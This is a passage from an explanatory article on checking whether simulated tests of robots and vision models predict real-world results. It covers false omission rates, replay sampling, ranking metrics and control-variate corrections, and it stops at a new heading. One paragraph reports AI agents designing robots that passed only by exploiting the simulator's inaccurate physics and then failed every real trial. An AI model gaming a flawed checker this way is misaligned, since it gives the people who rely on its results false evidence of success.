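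Recall is the share of real failures that the simulation caught. In the sample, 45 tests failed outdoors and 40 of them had failed in simulation, which gives a recall of 89%. That looks excellent, but half the sample consists of simulated failures, which make up only a tenth of the full test set. The last column of the table corrects for this. The five missed failures stand for 90 tests and the 40 confirmed failures for 80, so the real failure rate is

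$$\frac{900 \times \frac{5}{50} + 100 \times \frac{40}{50}}{1000} = \frac{90 + 80}{1000} = 17\%.$$

The failure rate in simulation was 10%. Recall is now 47%, because the simulation predicted only 80 of the 170 real failures. The false omission rate is still 10%, because it depends only on the tests that passed in simulation, and the developers chose those at random.

Five failures in 50 is weak evidence. The exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the failure rate among passes runs from 3.3% to 21.8%. If the true rate were 3.3%, five or more failures in 50 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 21.8%, five or fewer would be equally rare. The 900 passes could therefore include 30 to 196 missed failures. With the 80 confirmed failures held fixed, the overall real failure rate would be between 11% and 28%, with recall falling from 73% to 29% as that rate rises.

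Most of this uncertainty comes from the passes, since each replayed pass represents nine times as many tests as each replayed failure. If the developers had replayed 87 passes and 13 failures, the standard error of the real failure rate would have been about 3.1 percentage points instead of 3.9. A team that wants to know whether its passes hold in the real world would do better to replay mostly passes, though an even split makes sense if it cares equally about false alarms.

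Replays also take more work than simulated draws. The box of fog and sun settings that the owner asked about contained 640 of the 900 passes, so about 36 of the 50 replayed passes should come from inside it. Even if all 36 pass again outdoors, the formula that gave a bound of about 1% from 300 simulated draws without a failure would give a bound of about 8% on the outdoor failure rate. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 outdoor tests without a failure.

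### Rebuilding still scenes

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) reports the replay closest to the robot's, but it used single images, each with a fixed camera position. 3DB is a testing framework that renders objects under many combinations of pose, background and camera setting and records where a vision model fails. To check it against reality, the researchers furnished a studio room and built a 3D copy with the same geometry, materials and lighting. They collected household objects with matching 3D models, some from a public set and others they bought and scanned.

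They then ran ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on renderings of these objects in the virtual room. For each object, they picked five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, and rebuilt all ten in the real room. A phone app laid a see-through copy of the rendering over the live camera view so the photographer could line up the object before taking the picture. The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering 85% of the time.

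The study uses "positive" to mean correctly classified, so its positive predictive value is the share of simulated passes that also pass in reality. In studies that use "positive" to mean a failure, that share is one minus the false omission rate, and positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of simulated failures that also fail in reality.

The same overall agreement of 85% can hide very different results for passes and failures. If the simulated tests were half passes and half failures, the 15% disagreement could mean that 15% of each group changed, that every failure repeated but 30% of the passes failed in the real world, or that every pass held but 30% of the failures were false alarms. The 85% also doesn't carry over to a test set with a different share of passes. The robot's own replays agree 85% of the time in the sample and 89% after weighting, yet the simulation misses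 more than half of the real failures.

Agreement was better for objects made of simple materials, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, than for metallic ones such as the hammer and the drill. Leclerc and colleagues had already adjusted the reflectance and roughness of their scanned objects by hand, because scanning tends to record reflections as part of an object's colour. They suggest that more precise textures might raise agreement, but did not test this. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026), a newer study of robot arms, supports this suggestion. It isolated highlights on materials and shadows from lights as factors in the visual gap, and concluded that simulators need physically based materials and plausible lighting if a robot's simulated success rate is to match its real one. This is a reason to include reflective jackets and wet coats in the delivery robot's replays, since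 a result from a woman in a matt wool coat may not hold for them.

### Repeating drives on a track

To repeat a simulated driving test in the real world, researchers have to reproduce movements as well as appearances. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, as it turned right at a junction where a pedestrian started to cross and then hesitated. The study simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they stood there. In 2% of the simulations, the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, which counted as unsafe.

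The researchers chose seven of these tests for the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. In simulation, two were unsafe, two were safe and surrounded by other safe tests, and three were marginal, meaning safe but with unsafe tests close by. About eight people spent half a day setting up and calibrating the equipment and another half day on about 25 runs. The platform could not start automatically when the car reached a given point, so the team started a timer when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand.

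In the 23 real-world runs reported, tests that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe again in five of eight runs (62.5%, exact 95% confidence interval 24% to 91%), including one collision. Tests that were safe or marginal in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). The simulation therefore missed one failure in 15 runs (6.7%, interval 0.2% to 32%). These intervals are too narrow because they treat the runs as independent, while the 15 runs of safe and marginal tests repeat only five different tests.

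The one missed failure was the near miss mentioned in the first section, and it came from a marginal test. Its simulated distance was 5.85 metres, larger than the 5.45 metres of one of the two robustly safe tests. That result alone did not indicate a risk, but the failures at nearby settings did. For the robot, this suggests also checking the scores at nearby settings before trusting a pass.

These results also show why weighting needs random sampling. The simulation had caught five of the six unsafe drives in the 23 runs, a recall of 83%. Weighting the runs to match the full set, in which 98% of the tests were safe in simulation, would lower recall to 16%. That figure is almost certainly too low, because ten of the 15 runs representing the safe tests were chosen for being close to failure. Neither figure is a usable estimate of the share of unsafe drives the simulator would catch.

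A more basic limitation for testing vision models is that the car detected obstacles with a laser scanner, not with its cameras. The researchers traced one of the six unsafe drives to a failure to perceive the pedestrian, one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would go, and four to planning, where the car kept switching between yielding and overtaking. The study is good evidence that simulation can find dangerous situations worth testing on a track, but it provides very little evidence about how well rendered camera images substitute for real ones.

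*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) tested steering from camera images alone, using a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth scale model car, on an 11-metre indoor track. The researchers built a virtual track from a high-resolution picture of the real one and matched the virtual camera's field of view, focal length, height and frame rate to the real camera's. Each of three steering networks drove one lap under each of 19 image corruptions, such as blur, fog filters and changes of contrast, at each of five strengths. The researchers ran all 285 tests in both simulation and the real world, so the results need no weighting.

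The researchers scored each lap by whether the car left the track, where it did so and whether it recovered. The score was the same in simulation and in the real world in 58% of the tests, worse for the physical car in 27% and worse for the virtual car in 15%. In a separate analysis of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed physically, though the study's main table lists 88 such passes under corruption, so the two counts don't quite match. Judging by the totals, about nine in ten of the simulated failures were also physical failures. The simulator also caught close to nine in ten of the physical failures, but its passes were still not safe to rely on.

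The false omission rate was 43% for DAVE-2, the network that passed most often in simulation, 27% for Chauffeur, and 5% for Epoch, which passed least often. The types of corruption each network passed under explain much of this difference. DAVE-2 passed 15 blur tests in simulation but only 7 physically, and 7 tests of brightness, contrast or saturation but only 1 physically, so at least 14 of its missed failures came from these two groups. Epoch's rate was low partly because more than half of its simulated passes were under reduced resolution, which the physical car also handled well. A simulator's overall false omission rate is therefore an average over types of corruption, and a team that cares about fog would need to replay enough fog tests to calculate a separate rate for them.

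Unlike blur, deliberate attacks tended to affect the physical car less than the virtual one. In 36 tests with added patterns designed to push the car off the road, the physical car did better in 16 and no worse in the rest. The researchers suggest that the variability and noise of real images make the attacks less effective. A team using this simulator would miss failures caused by blur and get false alarms from attacks.

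These figures are hard to attribute to the sim-to-real gap alone. Each test had only one virtual lap and one real lap, so some of the disagreement is due to chance. The researchers also trained each network twice, once on virtual laps and once on real ones, so they compared two versions of each network rather than the same network in both worlds. The robot's developers have to run the same detector, with the same weights and threshold, in simulation and in the real world.

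Stocco and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of physical tests. They measured how uncertain a network was in simulation by making it predict repeatedly with random parts switched off, then selected for physical replay only the passed tests with above-median uncertainty. Of the 42 tests they selected, 21 failed physically, compared with 4 of the 44 they set aside. Replaying only the selected tests would find missed failures quickly but overstate how common they are, giving a false omission rate of 50% when the true figure was 29%. Also replaying a random sample of the less uncertain tests, and weighting the two groups, would correct the estimate.

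### The rover study's 120 comparisons

The newest of these experiments had the worst result for tests that passed in simulation. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small rover that follows a taped track using its camera. They altered the camera's images and left the scene itself unchanged. They used an automated search to find patterns of up to ten small noisy circles that would change the rover's steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. The search produced 600 patterns, and the researchers ran each one twice in simulation.

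The researchers replayed 60 patterns on the physical rover, once each. They chose 30 that had driven the simulated rover off the track, including ten that did so quickly, ten slowly and ten in between. The other 30 had not driven it off, and of these, ten altered few pixels, ten altered many and ten were in between. After each battery charge, the rover had to complete two normal laps before testing resumed.

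The researchers report the following counts.

| | Physical rover stayed on track | Physical rover left track |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated rover stayed on track** | 31 | 28 |
| **Simulated rover left track** | 3 | 58 |

They calculate a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.67 from these results. They conclude that simulation is good for picking out likely failures but can't show that a pattern is safe. The table strongly supports that conclusion, since 28 of the 59 simulated passes failed on the physical rover, a false omission rate of 47%.

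The counts add up to 120 because Sohail and colleagues compared each of the 60 physical runs with both simulator runs and treated the two comparisons as independent. The right-hand column adds up to 86, so 43 of the 60 physical runs failed. Counting each run twice barely changes the percentages but makes them look more certain than they are. If the 59 comparisons in the false omission rate are treated as independent, 28 failures give a 95% interval of about 34% to 61%. With 14 failures in 30, which is closer to the number of patterns behind the rate, the interval is about 28% to 66%.

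The same double counting seems to affect another result. Patterns that made the simulated rover fail early also tended to make the physical rover fail early, with a correlation of 0.617 between the two failure times. Sohail and colleagues say that this covers 27 patterns that caused failures in both environments, and give a p-value of $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The standard test statistic for a correlation $r$ over $n$ pairs is

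$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

With 27 pairs, $t$ is 3.9 and the p-value is about $6 \times 10^{-4}$. The published value requires 58 pairs, which is the number of simulator runs in the bottom right cell of the table. At two runs each, 27 patterns account for only 54 of those runs, and the other four may come from patterns that failed in just one of their two simulations. The relationship is probably real either way, but with 27 pairs the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.31 to 0.81, so it could be anywhere from weak to strong.

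The simulated and physical tracks had different shapes, which is a bigger problem for reading the 47% as a sim-to-real gap. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, and the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues made them different to see whether the patterns worked on more than one layout. They say the physical rover left the track sooner because it had less room to recover. The layout could also explain the 28 missed failures, because a pattern that the rover could survive on a straight might have thrown it off in a tight bend, even in simulation. The criteria for failure also differed. The simulator measured the rover's distance from the centre line, while on the physical track both front wheels had to cross the line and the camera had to lose sight of it. Running the same 60 patterns on a simulated U-shaped track would show how many of the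 missed failures are due to the layout.

Weighting the results to match the full set of patterns raises the rover's recall, whereas it lowered the robot's. The researchers replayed equal numbers of simulated passes and failures, but about 70% of the full set made the simulated rover fail. With that share, about 81% of all the patterns would make the physical rover fail, and the simulation would catch 82% of those failures, compared with 67% in the replayed sample. These figures are approximate because the researchers did not choose the patterns at random within each half. The recall is also little evidence of how well the simulation would predict failures in fog or glare, because a search designed these patterns to throw the rover off its track.

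### Why passes held in some studies and not in others

| Study | Simulated passes that failed in reality | Simulated failures that failed again |
|---|---|---|
| Leclerc and colleagues | 0–30%, going by overall agreement | 70–100%, going by overall agreement |
| *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* | 1 of 15 (7%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Stocco and colleagues | 25 of 86 (29%) | About 91% |
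| Sohail and colleagues | 28 of 59 (47%) | 58 of 61 (95%) |

The middle column is not a sound basis for ranking the four simulators, because the false omission rate depends on how common real failures are among the tests as well as on the simulator. In the rover study, the simulation missed 33% of the physical failures and raised a false alarm on 9% of the physical passes. If only 5% of the tests failed in reality, fewer than 2% of the passes from a simulator with those same error rates would be missed failures. The figure for the rover was 47%, and most of its physical runs failed. Anyone who quotes a false omission rate should therefore say how the tests were chosen and how many failed.

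How close a passing test came to failing matters for a similar reason. Every rover pattern came from a search for patterns that disturb the steering, so even those that passed in simulation may have come close to causing a failure, and a small difference between simulation and the real world would be enough to cause one. On the car track, by contrast, the robustly safe tests were surrounded by other safe tests, and none of their five runs failed.

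The studies also differ in how closely the real test matched the simulated one. Leclerc and colleagues lined up each photograph with its rendering, and the model had to give only one correct answer per image. The rover had to stay on a track shaped differently from the simulated one for a whole lap, during which small errors could build up. The Donkey Car test falls between the two, because the track and camera matched the simulation but the networks were trained separately and the car had a real motor, battery and floor.

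A pass in simulation is least trustworthy when someone has optimised against the simulator. Nehme and colleagues measured this effect directly, though with robot designs rather than vision models. They define the sim-to-real gap as the probability that a design that passed in simulation fails in reality (the false omission rate). AI agents designed small robots from standard parts and revised them until they passed in a physics simulator. The researchers built 15 of the first designs that passed, and none crossed the real obstacle course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted out of mesh. The agents had found designs that worked in the simulator's inaccurate physics.

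After an agent had corrected the simulator using bench measurements and videos of the failures, 66% of the simulated passes were also passes on the real course. The corrected simulator had predicted 35 of the 38 outcomes used to build and check it, including 9 of the 10 kept aside for validation. These are different measures, but the drop suggests that a corrected simulator may be less accurate on new runs. If the robot's developers adjust their fog model until it reproduces their 100 replays, they need new replays to check whether the adjustment works elsewhere. They also need new replays if they retrain the detector on simulated fog until it passes, because the 10% false omission rate applies to the old detector, and the new one may have learned something that is only true of the renderer's fog.

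### Correct answers, safe drives and unchanged outputs

None of the four vision and driving studies was designed to test whether an output that stays the same in simulation also stays the same in the real world. Leclerc and colleagues compared whether the classifier was right in each, and the driving studies compared whether the vehicle stayed safe or on the track. For a classifier, being right and being unchanged overlap, because a classifier that gives the correct label before and after a perturbation has not changed its answer. But the real-world test has to cover both the original and the perturbed settings, since testing only the perturbed one doesn't show what the classifier's answer was before.

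Suppose the developers conclude from a simulated test that the robot's detector finds the woman in clear air and still finds her in fog. If the detector misses her outdoors in 2% of clear settings and 10% of foggy ones, that conclusion fails for at most 12% of the clear and foggy pairs. The developers can get this bound from two separate sets of replays, without matching each foggy photograph to a clear one. They can't bound the change in her detection score this way, because the score could fall by 0.05 in some fogs and 0.40 in others even if the detector found her in every photograph. To measure those changes, they need a clear and a foggy photograph of the same scene, as in the earlier calculation with the gap.

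Developers who repeat a simulated test in the real world should record what the detector outputs, not just whether fog changes it. If the detector finds a woman in both clear air and fog in simulation, but misses her in both in the real world, fog has not changed the output in either test. A comparison that checks only for change would therefore record that the results agree.

Two of the driving studies come closer to testing preservation. Before the corruption tests, each of Stocco and colleagues' networks had driven 50 normal laps in its own world without leaving the track, and the physical rover had to finish its normal laps before testing resumed. If a corrupted lap then failed, the perturbation had probably changed the outcome. However, these studies tested only whether the lap stayed safe, and the steering commands may have changed a great deal on laps that passed.

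Leclerc and colleagues also measured how often a classifier's answer stayed the same, but only in simulation. They filled a virtual coffee mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and the answer stayed constant from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and its answers shifted towards others such as "bucket" and "pill bottle" as the mixture changed. The test would be easy to repeat with a real mug on a table and a fixed camera, but the researchers' physical experiment did not include it.

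Such a replay has to change one thing at a time in the real world as well. *RoboSnap* (2026) shows a workable way to do this with a robot arm. The researchers started from a fixed setup and made one change in each test: they moved the target object by about 10 cm, added other objects to the table, switched off the room light, laid a tablecloth, moved the camera or changed the arm's starting position. Outdoors, the robot's developers have less control, because a foggy morning and a clear one will differ in more than fog. They can keep the place, the volunteer, her coat and the sun's elevation the same, and photograph the clear scene on several days to see how much the score varies without fog.

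They should also repeat the earlier check on the empty pavement. At each setting, the volunteer can step out of view while the robot takes one more photograph.

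## Which scores, rankings and sensitivities carry over

From the replays, the robot's developers have a false omission rate of about 10%, which they can use to judge how far to trust a single simulated pass. They will probably also make broader claims in their test report, such as that fog is a bigger problem than low sun, or that a new detector copes with fog better than the old one. Some of these claims may hold in the real world even if others don't.

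### Four claims and what each one needs

| Claim | What the simulator has to get right | Real tests that can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fog hurts the detector | The direction of the change | Photographs of the same people in clear air and in fog |
| Fog hurts the detector more than low sun does | Which of the two changes is larger | Photographs of the same people in clear air, in fog and under a low sun |
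| Detector A is more robust to fog than detector B | Which detector loses more | Both detectors on the same clear and foggy photographs |
| The detector misses 10% of people in fog | The failure rate itself | A random sample of the fog the robot will meet |

To see why a simulator can support one claim and not another, let $S_{m,d}$ be the real success rate of model $m$ in condition $d$, and split the simulator's error into three parts:

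$$S^{\text{sim}}_{m,d} = S_{m,d} + b_m + c_d + e_{m,d}.$$

The term $b_m$ is an error that affects model $m$ in every condition, perhaps because the model handles rendered skin badly. The term $c_d$ is an error that affects every model in condition $d$, for example because the simulated fog is too thin. The remainder, $e_{m,d}$, is specific to model $m$ in condition $d$.

When we compare one model in clear air and in fog, the model term $b_m$ cancels, but the difference between the two values of the condition term $c_d$ remains. Comparing two models in the same fog cancels $c_d$ and leaves the difference between their values of $b_m$. If we compare how much each model loses between clear air and fog, both terms cancel and only the $e_{m,d}$ terms remain. Nothing cancels for the failure rate itself, so it is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate from a simulator.

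"More robust" can mean that a detector performs better in fog or that its performance drops less. If the share of people found falls from 95% to 80% in fog for detector A and from 85% to 78% for detector B, A is more robust in the first sense and B in the second. The report should state which comparison it makes.

Even the direction of a change can be wrong in simulation. In the comparison at the Eindhoven intersection, rain at night lowered both detectors' real precision and slightly raised their simulated precision. Checking the direction takes few photographs. If fog lowers a person's score by 0.31 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between people, ten pairs of photographs are enough to estimate the average loss to within about 0.07.

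Comparing two detectors also takes fairly few photographs if both run on the same ones, because only the photographs where they disagree matter. Suppose that out of 100 foggy photographs, detector A alone finds the woman in 12 and detector B alone finds her in 3. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

### Which factors do the damage

Some reports call a model "robust" without naming the factor. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gave an early reason to avoid this. It compared how classifiers coped with synthetic changes, which alter the pixels of existing photographs, and with natural differences between sets of unaltered photographs. Robustness to the synthetic changes predicted robustness to the natural differences weakly at best. Training on more diverse data was the only remedy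 that helped with several of the natural differences.

These results describe classifiers from 2020, and the relationship may be different for current models. They also don't show whether simulated fog predicts the effect of real fog, because the study's synthetic and natural changes were of different kinds. But a good score on blur and noise filters was poor evidence of how well a classifier would handle photographs that differed in other ways.

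Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) rank the factors they tested in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in CARLA at 30 miles per hour. They averaged the "stop sign" scores of five detectors and required the average to reach 0.75 while the car could still stop in time, at least 25.55 metres from the sign. Their first set of tests used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog and the sun's two angles, and four levels of obstruction, for a total of $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios. A second set added 1,056 scenarios with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction.

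Fog and a low sun reduced performance the most among the weather factors, but this ranking depends on the levels tested. In the first set, fog ranged from none to 67% of CARLA's maximum, and the sun ranged from 57° above the horizon to 10° below it, or from day to night. Fog might have ranked much lower if it had only gone up to 20%. A fair comparison for the robot would use the ranges of fog and sun angle that it will meet at work.

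Vassilev and colleagues also made two real drives, both with a person partly hiding the stop sign. At 10 miles per hour, the detectors' average score was high from about 28 to 12 metres, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres, and recovered just before the stopping distance. At 25 miles per hour, it stayed near zero until the car had passed the stopping distance of 19 metres, even between 28 and 19 metres, where the slower drive had scored high. The difference may be due to speed, since real camera images blur at speed and CARLA's don't, or to the person's exact position.

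Vassilev and colleagues conclude that the real drives confirm the simulated findings, though they call this validation qualitative. The drives show that these detectors can miss a partly hidden sign outdoors. But the study reports no real drive with the sign in full view, so the drives can't show how much the person contributed to the failures. It also reports no real test of fog or low sun, the two factors it ranked highest. The Eindhoven simulator greatly exaggerated the effect of darkness, and these two drives don't rule out a similar error here.

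The study's measure of sensitivity, the spread of the five detectors' scores, can miss a failure that all the detectors share, because it treats disagreement as the sign of trouble. In the faster drive, the spread was almost zero while all five detectors missed the sign. Vassilev and colleagues treat a low average with a low spread as a systemic failure, so any report of the spread should include the average.

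### Measuring whether a simulator ranks models correctly

Most recent work on rankings involves robot arms. Researchers compare policies, which are programs that turn camera images into movements, to see whether the best policy in simulation is also the best on a real robot. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes built for this purpose. The researchers report a strong correlation between simulated and real performance across about 1,500 test runs on two kinds of robot. They aimed to preserve the policies' relative performance rather than to reproduce each result.

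They use two measures. Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$ is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), takes account of how much each ranking error matters. With real success rates $R_i$ and simulated ones $R^{\text{sim}}_i$ for $N$ policies, it is

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(R^{\text{sim}}_i < R^{\text{sim}}_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

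The bracket equals 1 if the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real performance difference among its wrongly ordered pairs, then averages these differences over all policies. An average of zero means every pair is in the right order.

The table applies these measures, along with Spearman's rank correlation, to three detectors and three simulators. (All values are illustrative.)

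| | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Detector B | 78% | 72% | 55% | 48% |
| Detector C | 50% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MMRV | | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0 |

Simulator 1 swaps two detectors that are almost equally good, which hardly matters. Simulator 2 ranks detector C above detector B, which is a serious mistake. Spearman's correlation is the same for both errors because it uses only the order, while MMRV is 14 times as large for simulator 2. Simulator 3 gets a perfect result on all three measures although every success rate is 30 points too low, so none of these measures can support a claim about the failure rate.

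Li and colleagues point out another weakness of Pearson's correlation. Small random differences can change it drastically if all the policies perform about equally well in reality.

A correlation also depends on which results are included. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, computes its correlations over 16 pairs of a method and a task. A simulator could score well on such a measure by reproducing which tasks are hard, even if its results often put the wrong method ahead within a task. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV to compare the order of methods on individual tasks. With only 16 pairs, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.93.

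Rankings can be stable across many simulated conditions and still be wrong. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt scenes from robot videos, changed their backgrounds, colours and object positions, and compared six models. All the models did worse under the changes, but their ranking stayed consistent. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one scene. However, if a model handles rendered images badly in general, the error $b_m$ is present in every simulated condition and keeps the model at the same wrong rank.

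*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the difference between simulated and real success rates as well as MMRV. It also proposes estimating the probability that real success exceeds a chosen threshold, given the simulated result. That probability is closer to what the robot's owner needs, but the paper leaves the experiments for later.

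### Correct rankings with the wrong weaknesses

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) measured both the rankings and the sensitivities of five vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The models, three versions of π0 and two of GR00T, performed nine tabletop tasks on a real robot arm and in three simulated benchmarks, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM.

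The researchers changed the lighting and image quality ("vision"), the positions of objects ("layout"), the wording of the instruction ("language"), or the objects themselves ("behavior"). In total they ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts. For each model $m$ and kind of change $d$ in environment $e$, they computed a normalized sensitivity from the success rates $S$:

$$I_{e,m,d} = \frac{\max_{d'} S_{e,m,d'} - S_{e,m,d}}{\max_{d'} S_{e,m,d'} - \min_{d'} S_{e,m,d'}}.$$

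For each model, the least harmful change gets a sensitivity of 0 and the most harmful gets 1. If a model succeeds in 70% of attempts under changed lighting, 65% with reworded instructions, 50% with a new layout and 40% with unfamiliar objects, its sensitivities are 0, 0.17, 0.67 and 1. The table gives the average sensitivities over the five models and the average rank correlation between each benchmark and the real robot.

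| | Vision | Layout | Language | Unfamiliar objects | Spearman correlation of model rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 | |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested | 0.40 |

VLA-Arena ranked the five models in the same order as the real-robot tests when instructions changed, and in nearly the same order when layouts changed. But it identified layout changes as the models' greatest weakness, while unfamiliar objects did the most harm on the real robot. A team that relied on it might have chosen a good model and then tried to fix the wrong weakness.

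These results are compatible because a ranking compares models under one kind of change, while a sensitivity compares kinds of change for one model. Suppose a simulator makes new layouts 30 points too hard for every model. This is an error in $c_d$, so the ranking under layout changes stays correct, but layout looks like every model's main weakness. An error in $b_m$ can change the ranking while leaving each model's pattern of weaknesses intact.

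The robot's developers could make the same mistake. If their simulator renders fog too thin, they may still rank two detectors correctly in fog, but their report will understate the effect of fog relative to that of low sun.

The exact rankings in the study are uncertain. Each model's real success rate comes from about 45 attempts, five at each of nine tasks. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, or 10 for the difference between two models. If a simulator ranked five models at random, its Spearman correlation with the real ranking would be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time.

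The sensitivity formula can also magnify noise. It rescales any set of success rates to run from 0 to 1, so rates of 71%, 70%, 70% and 69% would give sensitivities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The success rates should therefore appear next to the sensitivities.

Training the models briefly on data from the simulator before testing them there improved REALM's agreement with reality. The average Spearman correlation of the rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.88, and the average error in the sensitivities fell from 0.11 to 0.04. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of weaknesses matched reality less well than with no extra training, which the paper attributes mainly to overfitting in a simple simulated environment.

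They found the best amount by comparing several amounts with the real results, so it needs confirming on new real tests, as does a fog model adjusted to fit the replays. The method also doesn't suit the robot, whose developers have to test the weights it will use.

### Correcting a simulated failure rate with real tests

For the failure rate itself, the developers can combine many simulated tests with a few real ones. They draw all the settings from the conditions in which the robot will work, run every setting in simulation, and choose some at random to repeat outdoors. Let $\bar F$ be the average real result of the repeated tests, $\bar G_{\text{paired}}$ their average simulated result, and $\bar G_{\text{extra}}$ the average over the other simulated tests. The estimate is

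$$\hat\mu = \bar F + \beta\,(\bar G_{\text{extra}} - \bar G_{\text{paired}}).$$

Suppose the detector fails 10% of many thousands of simulated tests. When 100 of those tests are repeated outdoors, it fails 20 of them, compared with 13 of the same 100 in simulation. These 100 tests were harder than average in simulation and probably in reality too, so 20% probably overestimates the real failure rate. Setting $\beta = 1$ subtracts the full 3-point difference between the simulated rates, which gives an estimate of $20 + (10 - 13) = 17\%$.

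Statisticians call this technique control variates when they choose the weight $\beta$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, adapted it to robots and cars. With $n$ paired tests, $k$ extra simulated tests and a correlation of $\rho$ between simulated and real results, the variance at the best weight is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

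As the number of simulated tests grows, the factor in brackets approaches $1 - \rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.6, 100 real tests are then worth about 156, and at 0.9 about 526. The correlation between simulated and real failures in the robot's 1,000 tests is about 0.56, based on the weighted results of the replays. A random set of 100 replays would therefore be worth about 145, which is a useful gain but doesn't remove the need for outdoor tests.

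The simulator only has to match reality in which tests are hard. Its results can be wrong on average, because the paired tests correct a constant error.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives through intersections and simulated reconstructions of those drives. The simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Combining 138 real episodes with 781 extra simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real episodes. Even a perfect correlation could not have raised that number above 919, the total number of episodes. Correlations this high are probably easier to reach when the simulator replays the same recorded traffic than when it is used to predict how a detector will respond to new weather.

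For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the method gave almost no benefit. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the 200 paired tests to learn a better prediction of the real result from the simulated one. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but lowered the variance by only about 6%, because those 50 tests were no longer available for the estimate. They describe the gain as equivalent to 38% more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the 50 tests used for learning.

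*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related method called prediction-powered inference. Its version, SureSim, corresponds to a fixed weight of $\beta = 1$ and produces confidence intervals that are valid even for small samples. If simulated and real results vary equally, this weight multiplies the variance by $2(1-\rho)$, so the method helps only when the correlation exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.6, 100 real tests combined with simulation are as precise as 125 real tests alone, compared with 156 at the optimal weight.

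They tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with 60 paired tests in each experiment.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

At the best weight and with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.72 would save 52% of the real-world tests, and a correlation of 0.59 would save 35%. In the last experiment, π0 did well on most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. A team should therefore measure the correlation on a small batch of paired tests before it pays for a large simulation.

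Badithela and colleagues also warn that the usual confidence intervals for control variates can be too narrow in small samples. In a check that used one simulator in place of the real world, these intervals tended to contain the true average less often as the number of simulated tests grew.

Both methods assume that the real and simulated tests come from the domain of interest. If the robot's developers test only on mornings with thin fog, when the simulator is accurate, the correction will be close to zero and their estimate will stay near 10%, even if the true rate across all the robot's conditions is 17%. More simulation will only make the wrong estimate look more precise. If they deliberately choose difficult tests, they have to weight the results, as with the replays. The extra simulated tests also have to match the domain. In the SureSim experiments, the extra objects came from online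 libraries rather than from the set of real objects, so the guarantee depends on the two collections being alike.

These methods estimate an average, which limits their use for rare failures. If the detector fails in 1% of real tests, there is a 37% chance that 100 such tests will contain no failures. In that case, the developers could not measure how well the simulator predicts failures.

### When several simulators agree

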